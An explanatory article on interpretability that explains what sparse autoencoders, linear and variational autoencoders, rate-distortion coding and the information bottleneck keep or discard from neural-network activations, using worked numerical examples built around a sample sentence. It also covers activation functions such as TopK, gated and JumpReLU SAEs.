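# What sparse autoencoders and other bottlenecks discard, and how to interpret what they keep

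## What it means for a representation to keep or discard something

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody decided in advance what each number should stand for. Researchers can try to interpret these numbers by passing them through a bottleneck, a stage that outputs only a restricted code, so that everything after it depends on that code. The code can be a shorter list, a long list that is almost all zeros, a set of scores for named concepts, or a piece of text.

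The best-known bottleneck in current work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the numbers inside a larger model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The weights make up the SAE's code. Each unit of the code is called a latent, and researchers hope that a person can say what each latent means. Because the code is restricted, it usually leaves something out. We can't identify what is missing until we know what the numbers are and in what sense they can contain anything.

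### Activations, the residual stream and directions

An illustration for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses the sentence "The storm was so bad, it was raining cats & dogs all night". A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so it computes 26 successive activations for the token "dogs". The model works from left to right, so the activation at "raining" contains no information about the cats. The whole idiom is available at "dogs", so that is where to look for something like "heavy rain" rather than "pets".

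Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After any layer, this vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but it is already a bottleneck before any researcher adds another. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that could have contributed is about 100 times the number of dimensions. The paper also found hints that some components clear space in the stream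 by adding the negative of what an earlier layer put there.

A direction in activation space is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation, usually scaled to length 1. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For example, the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while the same activation and the direction (0.8, −0.6) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If the first direction stood for weather and the second for pets, this activation would have a weather component of 5 and a pets component of 0. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0. In the residual stream, such directions are no more special than any others, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's outputs.

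### Why researchers look for more features than neurons

The idea that meanings correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation x is approximately a sum,

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where each w is the direction of one feature (a property that the model itself represents) and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. At "dogs" the sum might have a large term for heavy rain, a middling one for figurative language and a small one for animals. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to a famous result on word vectors as support: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". They also argue that networks consist mostly of linear operations, for which this is the natural format. It remains a hypothesis. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter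 of Sparse Autoencoders*, list results that fit it badly, among them circular structures in the Mistral and Llama models that need more than one dimension each.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Features on almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little. When one is active, the others look slightly active too. Representing more features is worth this interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together.

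Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a network had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along the same line. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and some other researchers dispute that superposition explains much in those networks.

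The hypothesis did, however, explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, and examining neurons one at a time won't separate the features. A researcher should instead look for more directions than there are neurons, as SAEs do. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with between about 16,000 and about a million latents on the Gemma 3 models.

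### Three places where something goes missing

Information in the storm sentence can be lost before it reaches a researcher's claim about what the model represents. The loss can happen inside the model, at the bottleneck, or in the label that someone gives to a latent. These losses have different remedies, and it is easy to blame an SAE for one that happened in the model or the label.

The model may drop a detail of the input before the activation forms. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final vectors of two different texts come arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, until the computer's arithmetic is not precise enough to distinguish them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that different prompts lead to different internal vectors, so one could in principle recover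 the prompt from the vector. These results are compatible because two vectors can differ in exact arithmetic and still be too close for a computer to tell apart. In a text as short as the storm sentence, details probably become harder to detect more often than they disappear. But if a detail is lost, no SAE trained on that activation can have a latent for it, and its absence from the dictionary is due to the model rather than the SAE.

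The code at the bottleneck drops part of the activation. Researchers can compute this loss by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. If the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3), the reconstruction error is (0, 1). This error is a vector in the same space as the activation, so researchers can examine it directly.

A label can also lose information that the code keeps. Suppose a latent labeled "rain" is active on "raining", "pouring" and "drizzle" and, more weakly, on tears running down a face. A reader who sees only the label will make wrong predictions about the tears. McDougall and colleagues test labels by showing a language model passages on which a latent is active and passages on which it is not, and having it write an explanation. The model then has to use that explanation to sort a shuffled list of passages into active and inactive. Because the test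 is yes-or-no, a label can pass it perfectly without describing how strongly the latent responds to anything. A bad label can be repaired by returning to the latent and looking at more text.

### Why the code cannot give back what it lost

No such repair exists for the bottleneck, as long as one has only the code to work from. The reason is a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Write X for the activation, Z for the code and W for anything at all that one computes from the code alone. Then

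I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Z).

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. Processing the code further cannot yield more information about the activation than the code contains. For example, if two different activations produce the same code, every calculation that starts from that code gives the same result for both.

If four activations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, identifying one takes two bits. A code that is 0 for A or B and 1 for C or D carries one bit, so a decoder that receives a 0 has to guess between A and B and will be right half the time. If A were far more common than B, guessing A would nearly always be right, but that success would come from knowing that A is more common, and the decoder would be wrong every time B occurred.

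The inequality applies only when the code is the sole source of information about the input. If a researcher replaces the activation at "dogs" with its reconstruction and leaves the activations at other tokens unchanged, later layers can still get information about the rain from the position of "raining".

### Absent, or only hard to read

Each layer of a network computes its output from the one before, so the inequality implies that information about the input can only stay level or fall with depth. Yet researchers can often extract that information most easily from later layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a network's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe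 on the raw input misclassified 99% of pictures, while a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The pixels contained at least as much information about the class as the last block did, but not in a form that a linear probe could use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use an encrypted message to show how information can be present but unusable. In Shannon's sense, the message holds as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computing power would reveal one from the other, but it is useless to anyone without that power. They therefore define usable information relative to a set of permitted predictors. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow with processing, so a probe's score can rise from one layer to the next even though the later layer cannot restore lost information. Choi, Jung and Watanabe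 (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that linear probes for word identity in a speech model did best in the middle layers, but retraining the rest of the network as one large probe recovered more at every layer.

Superposition produces the same gap on a small scale. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of two features that share one dimension. Each is either on (1) or off (0), independently, and the single stored number is the first minus the second. So +1 means that only the first is on, and −1 that only the second is. Consider two ways of reading the features back, scored by R², the share of a feature's variation that the readout reproduces (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average):

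- A linear readout never gets above 0.5, however rare the features are.
- A readout that treats the positive and negative sides separately, setting the other side to zero, scores 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a feature is on. With p = 0.05 that is about 0.95.

A linear probe would score poorly here on features that are almost perfectly recoverable. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such cases non-linear superposition. But some information in this example is lost. When both features are on, the stored number is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as when both are off, so no readout, linear or non-linear, can distinguish the two cases.

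*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) examines how much the choice of readout matters in larger spaces. Suppose at most k features out of m are active at once, and the readout has to work for every such combination. If any method of reading is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If the readout must be linear, the requirement rises to nearly k² log(m/k). Ignoring logarithms, doubling k doubles the number of dimensions needed when any readout is allowed, but quadruples it when the readout must be linear. Adding a simple threshold to the linear readout does not help much.

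An SAE's encoder is roughly a linear map followed by a threshold, so a feature can be present in the activation but missing from the code because the encoder is too weak to detect it. A successful probe shows that a property is recoverable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate levels of claim, and require an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the output changes, before anyone says that a feature does something.

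### Counting what the code keeps

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so papers on SAEs report simpler numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

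The table works these out for four tokens of the storm sentence, with invented activations of a single number each. Their mean is 5.

| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raining | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| cats | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| & | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | | | 2 | 20 | 8 |

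The FVU is 2/20 = 0.1, so the explained variance is 90%, and L0 is 8/4 = 2. For real activations, the calculation is the same but uses squared distances between vectors. For a realistic L0, Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAEs, lists 80.47 for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. That SAE has about 16,000 latents, so about 0.5% of its latents are active on an average token.

Researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. As Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope*, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of an SAE's errors but not their effect on the model's predictions. Explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, has the same limitation. For example, if an activation has two independent dimensions with variances of 99 and 1, a code that keeps the first and discards the second has an explained variance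 of 99%. If only the second dimension distinguished "cats and dogs" meaning heavy rain from "cats and dogs" meaning the animals, the code has lost that distinction.

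## Codes with fewer dimensions than the input

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an estimate of the input. If the code had as many dimensions as the input, the network could simply copy everything. The most direct way to restrict the code is to give it fewer dimensions, which usually makes a complete copy impossible. Such an autoencoder is called undercomplete. Training normally minimizes the average squared reconstruction error, and this choice of error largely determines what information the code keeps.

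### The linear case and principal component analysis

Suppose the encoder is a matrix W₁ that maps each input x to k numbers, and the decoder is a matrix W₂ that maps those numbers back, so the reconstruction is W₂W₁x. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) starts from the classical theorem that, if the data have a mean of zero, the best W₂W₁ projects them onto the subspace spanned by their top k principal directions.

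Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the same directions without training. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of most variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The two methods agree because the squared error of a projection equals the variance along the directions it drops, so the error is smallest when those directions have the least variance.

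The autoencoder finds the subspace but not the individual directions within it. For any invertible matrix G, one can replace the encoder W₁ with GW₁ and the decoder W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ without changing the reconstruction, because G⁻¹G cancels. For example, one code might store two components a and b, while another stores a + b and a − b, from which the decoder recovers a as half their sum. Both reconstruct equally well, but each unit of the second code mixes two components. Interpreting a single unit of such a code on its own would therefore be a mistake.

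Kunin and colleagues prove that a common training penalty on the size of the weights removes part of this freedom, so one can compute the principal directions from the trained decoder. The penalty also shrinks what the code keeps and eliminates any direction whose variance is below the penalty's strength, however much data there is.

Training does not always reach the best solution. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share weights. It shows that if the starting weights are large and the data leave some directions empty, training can get stuck in those directions instead of finding the principal ones.

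### What 91% of the variance can leave out

Suppose an input has four independent components with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 14.25. A linear autoencoder with a two-dimensional code keeps the first two components, so it explains 13/14.25, or 91%, of the variance.

Now suppose each input is labeled "yes" if its fourth component is positive and "no" otherwise. A classifier given the original input can always be right by checking that component, but no classifier given the code can do better than guessing, because the fourth component is independent of everything the code kept. Adding a third dimension to the code would raise the explained variance to 98% without making the label any easier to predict.

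Nonlinear autoencoders can keep different structure than PCA does. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data with two hidden factors. The first adds variance along one direction. The second acts along another, but the data are scaled so that the variance there is no higher than in the background. The factors are uncorrelated but dependent. For instance, the second might tend to be high whenever the first is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

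PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it misses the second factor, as does a linear autoencoder. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit can pick up both factors, depending on the unit's activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. When the second factor correlates with the square of the first, ReLU can work but tanh fails. When the second factor correlates with the cube of the first but not with lower powers, tanh works and ReLU fails.

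The linear autoencoder nevertheless had lower reconstruction error on new data, so choosing between the two by that measure would have favored the one that missed the second factor.

### Spending bits instead of dimensions

The number of dimensions is a crude measure of how much information a code can hold, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could store any amount. Real codes have limited precision, and no finite number of bits can reproduce a continuous signal exactly (Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith, 2018, *Analog-to-Digital Compression*). Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, describes the minimum number of bits needed for a given average error.

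For independent Gaussian components and squared error, the answer is a rule called reverse water-filling. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) restates it. Choose a threshold δ, the "water level". A component with variance λ then has an error of

d = min(δ, λ)

and costs ½ log₂(λ/d) bits. Components above the threshold all end up with the same error. Components at or below it get no bits, and the decoder fills in their average value. With the four components from before, now assumed to be Gaussian, and a threshold of 1, the result is:

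| Variance | Bits | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total: 14.25 | 2.58 | 3.25 |

The third and fourth components vanish, although the third is exactly at the threshold and would get some bits if the threshold were any lower. The first two survive, but less precisely than in the two-dimensional code, which stored them exactly. The explained variance is therefore 77% rather than 91%. (The bit counts are theoretical minimums, which a coder can approach by encoding many samples together.)

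The fourth component gets bits only when the threshold falls below 0.25, by which point the code already assigns 5.58 bits to the other three. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that when the permitted error is high enough, only the component with the largest variance gets any bits. In this example, that happens at any threshold from 4 up to 9.

### Why a variational autoencoder leaves dimensions unused

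A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, puts a price on information during training. For each input, its encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every dimension of the code. The code itself is a random draw from the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which for each dimension is

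½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1. If that holds for every input, the dimension is pure noise and contains no information about the input. To store information there, the encoder has to move μ or shrink s, and either change increases the penalty. The penalty averaged over inputs is at least as large as the mutual information between the input and that dimension. A dimension is therefore worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

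If the encoder and decoder are linear and the decoder assumes noise with a variance of 1, we can calculate the best VAE for the four Gaussian components. It uses only two of its four available dimensions, with 1.58 bits for the first component and 1 bit for the second, the same as in the table. Kunin and colleagues describe the same cutoff in probabilistic PCA, the statistical model that underlies this linear case, where directions with less variance than the noise collapse to zero.

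A variant called the β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β. In the example, setting β = 5 raises the threshold from 1 to 5, so the code keeps only the first component. A dimension may therefore go unused only because the penalty was too high, even though the input had more to represent.

### Keeping what predicts a label

The codes so far all aim to reconstruct the input. In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which aims to predict something else instead. If X is the input, T the code and Y the thing to predict, the objective is to minimize

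I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit the code contains about the input. The second rewards each bit it contains about Y, and β sets the size of that reward. This β is a different quantity from the β in a β-VAE.

Let Y be the yes-or-no label that depends on the sign of the fourth component. A code that stores only this sign contains one bit about the input and one bit about the label, so its score is 1 − β. If β is below 1, no code can score higher, because the label contains only one bit and a code cannot contain more information about the label than about the input. If β is above 1, an empty code is best, with a score of 0.

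The reconstruction rule drops what carries little variance, whereas the information bottleneck drops what does not help to predict Y. In this example, the two-dimensional autoencoder keeps the first two components and loses the label, while the information bottleneck keeps the label but loses the first three components and the size of the fourth.

Rescaling also affects PCA and the information bottleneck differently. Multiplying the fourth component by 100 would put it first in PCA but would not change the information bottleneck's solution, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) stress this property in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*.

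However, the information bottleneck requires someone to choose Y in advance. A researcher who later wants to know about the first component can't learn about it from the code. The method is therefore poorly suited to exploring a model whose features nobody has listed yet. Sparse autoencoders instead follow the reconstruction rule, with a limit on how many latents are active, while concept bottlenecks start from a list of things to keep.

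### Do ordinary networks compress their inputs?

An ordinary classifier's training objective does not penalize keeping information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that such networks discard it anyway. If they are right, hidden layers gradually remove whatever the task does not need.

They trained small tanh networks, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. They repeated this with 50 networks that had different starting weights and training samples. For the first few hundred passes through the data, information about the label rose. In the much longer phase that followed, information about the input fell. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the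 weights using small random batches of data, and believed that it largely explained why the networks did not overfit. In their own results, though, the compression phase also removed information about the label when they trained on only 5% of the inputs.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU and found that the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, using a different estimator of mutual information. The tanh networks also compressed about as much when every update used the whole dataset, so the randomness of small batches was not the main cause.

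Their explanation depends on how the outputs are binned. As the weights of a tanh neuron grow during training, most of its outputs move close to −1 or 1. Nearly all outputs then fall in the two end bins, and the measured information drops to about one bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading over more bins.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that did compress. The critics tried two more estimators and still found no general compression phase. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, list six studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the six that did not observe it, a study of infinitely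 wide networks. His dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites later work in support of compression, including a study of ResNet image classifiers on the large ImageNet dataset.

### The trouble with measuring it

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) explains a more basic problem than the choice of estimator. In a tanh network without noise, the true mutual information between the input and a layer cannot fall during training. It is infinite for continuous inputs. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, almost any setting of the weights gives each input a different activation, so the information stays at 12 bits, however small the differences between activations are. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves approached this constant value.

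To get a meaningful quantity, they added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which made very close activations hard to distinguish. Mutual information could now fall, and in some networks it did, when inputs of the same class moved together into tight clusters. They concluded that the earlier experiments, too, had been measuring this clustering. The clustering is a real change in the network, but a sufficiently precise readout may still recover the differences within a cluster.

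They also found little support for the idea that compression prevents overfitting. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the error on new data began to rise late in training while two layers were compressing. A penalty that kept the neurons' outputs away from their limits eliminated the compression, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. In a larger network trained on MNIST, nearly all of 10,000 images had distinct codes in every layer, even when each neuron's output was reduced to its sign.

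Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a small number of values, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed in tanh networks, and no hidden layer did in ReLU networks. More complex networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, even at low precision. So binning does not fully explain the original observation, but the critics were right that it does not hold for networks in general.

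*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconsistent, and notes that networks can generalize well without compressing and can compress while generalizing poorly. The evidence is better for geometric compression, in which activations occupy fewer dimensions in deeper layers. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this evidence from vision and language models.

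Networks can also discard irrelevant input without a separate compression phase. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on inputs of which only some mattered for the task. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones, though total information about the input could keep rising throughout.

Newer work measures how much of the input a decoder can recover, rather than mutual information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet by training a linear decoder for each layer to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first to between 10% and 40% in the last in seven of the networks.

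Some of this loss comes from the shape of the network rather than from training. Recovery was lower when a layer's input varied along many directions relative to its number of output channels, and this correlation was strong in all nine networks. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, the effect on recovery differed between architectures. They measured recovery as a share of variance, so it could be 98% for a layer that had completely lost the fourth component of the example.

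## How a sparse autoencoder chooses what to keep

A sparse autoencoder has more latents than the activation has dimensions, but only a few of them can be active (above zero) on any one input. The autoencoder must rebuild the whole activation from those few, and whatever it can't rebuild is lost.

### One activation, step by step

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the standard SAE as

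z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the activation, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the activation function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors.

Suppose the activation at "dogs" is the two-dimensional vector (6, 1.4). The dictionary has four latents. "Heavy rain" adds (1, 0), "animals" adds (0, 1), and the other two add (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions with a bias of −0.5 on each, and σ is ReLU.

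1. Subtract the decoder bias. If b_dec is (1, 1), this leaves (5, 0.4).
2. Encode. Multiplying by each direction and adding −0.5 gives 4.5, −0.1, −5.5 and −0.9. These values are the pre-activations.
3. Apply the activation function. ReLU leaves the code (4.5, 0, 0, 0).
4. Decode. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (5.5, 1).
5. Compare. The reconstruction error is (0.5, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.41.

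Some SAEs skip the subtraction, which makes no difference to what the encoder can compute, because b_enc can absorb it.

The reconstruction has no animals in it and too little rain. Both faults follow from the training loss, which for most SAEs has the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + auxiliary terms.

S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The earliest SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the code's entries. With λ = 1, the loss on this token is 0.41 + 4.5 = 4.91.

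### Why a wide code can still be a bottleneck

These four latents form a bottleneck only because the penalty pushes them to stay inactive. Without the penalty, the encoder biases could be zero, and the resulting code, (5, 0.4, 0, 0), would reproduce the activation exactly.

In the Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of about 80, the code for an average token represents a 2,304-dimensional activation with about 80 nonzero numbers. Which latents are active also carries information, since specifying 80 out of 16,384 takes about 725 bits. With a million latents and the same L0, it would take about 1,205 bits.

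A wider dictionary loosens the bottleneck even if L0 stays the same. For this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, warn against comparing the errors of SAEs with different widths. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, but reveal nothing about the activation's structure.

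### The selection rule for one feature

Consider a feature of strength a whose direction is in the dictionary and at right angles to every other direction in use. If its latent takes the value z, the feature adds (a − z)² to the squared error. With an L1 penalty, the best z minimizes

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0.

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best choice is zero. So

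z = max(0, a − λ/2).

Any feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero, and every stronger one is reduced by λ/2. In the example, λ/2 is 0.5, so the heavy rain feature drops from 5 to 4.5 and the animals feature from 0.4 to 0. The encoder bias of −0.5 implemented this rule. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already pointed out that ReLU with an encoder bias acts as a shrinking function for positive values.

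Now suppose the penalty is λ for each active latent, whatever its value. An active latent can take the value a and leave no error, at a cost of λ. An inactive one costs a². The latent should therefore be active only if a² exceeds λ, and then at full strength. With λ = 1 in both cases, the results are:

| Strength a | z with an L1 penalty | z with a penalty on the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
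| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The count penalty drops the feature of strength 0.8 only because, at the same λ, its cutoff is 1 and the L1 penalty's is 0.5. Lowering the count penalty's λ to 0.25 brings its cutoff down to 0.5 as well. It then keeps the feature at 0.8, while the L1 penalty still reduces it to 0.3.

The count penalty is harder to train with than the L1 penalty, though it seems better in every other respect. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to reduce it. The L1 penalty provides a gradient everywhere above zero. However, halving the code and doubling the length of the dictionary's directions would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

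### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same constant loss of strength and calls it feature suppression, though others call it shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested for it by freezing a trained SAE's dictionary and its choice of active latents, then refitting the latents' values to minimize the error. The values rose on average in SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

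*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a small artificial network with known features. Refitting raised the values by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and lowered them by 0.05% in the TopK SAE. It also closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap, so shrinkage accounted for most of the gap in this case.

Scaling the values back up does not fix everything in larger SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that the L1 penalty also worsens the encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not change (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

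### Deciding whether a latent is active, and how strongly

In a ReLU SAE, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. This causes trouble because interference from other features can make a latent's pre-activation slightly positive when its own feature is absent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the dilemma. If the encoder bias is high, the latent is active on inputs that lack the feature. If the bias is low enough to prevent that, it also reduces the latent's value on inputs that do have the feature. The main alternatives to ReLU separate these decisions:

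- A gated SAE has one part that decides which latents are active and another that sets their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that decides.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of inputs, with k per input on average. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces this competition.
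- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold. Values above it pass unchanged, and the rest become zero.

The practical differences appear when inputs contain different numbers of features. Suppose the token "dogs" has two features, with strengths 5 and 0.4, and another token has six, with strengths 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. The dictionary contains all eight directions, which are at right angles to each other.

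| SAE | Code for "dogs" | Code for the other token | Total squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 1 | 4.5, 0 | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.91 | 3.5 |
| Gated, cutoff 0.5 | 5, 0 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 5, 0.4 | 3, 2.5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 0.97 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 0.97 | 3 |

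TopK keeps a feature of strength 0.4 on one token and drops one of strength 1.5 on the other because it gives each token the same number of places. It even has a place left over on "dogs". That place stays empty in this example, but with real activations a barely positive latent will nearly always fill it. The other four types can use more latents on the token that needs them. BatchTopK does this by taking places from "dogs", so during training, whether it keeps a weak feature also depends on what else is in the batch.

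JumpReLU gives the same result as BatchTopK here only because all its thresholds are equal. If the latent for the feature of strength 0.9 had a threshold of 0.7, the autoencoder would keep that feature. JumpReLU's training loss uses the count penalty, so the best threshold for a single feature of varying strength is √λ, as in the selection rule. To get around the missing gradient, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues consider the average loss over many inputs. Raising a threshold slightly deactivates the latent on the few inputs where it was only just active, which reduces the penalty but adds error. Training estimates the net effect on the loss from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses JumpReLU and the count penalty.

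One drawback is that L0 results from training instead of being set directly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203. TopK and BatchTopK keep L0 fixed by construction.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the loss instead of the activation function. They divide the dictionary into nested groups, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and all 100,000. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the errors. A latent among the first 1,000 can lower all three errors, while one among the last 90,000 can lower only one. Training therefore tends to put strong, common features in the smallest group and weaker ones outside it. The activation function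 still determines which latents are active on each input. With BatchTopK, an input with many features can use more latents than average, but the smallest group still has to approximate that input with few latents.

### How the types compare in practice

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality, even though the ReLU dictionaries were 50% larger to equalize training compute. The gated SAEs' reconstructions also had about the right length, while the ReLU SAEs' were too short.

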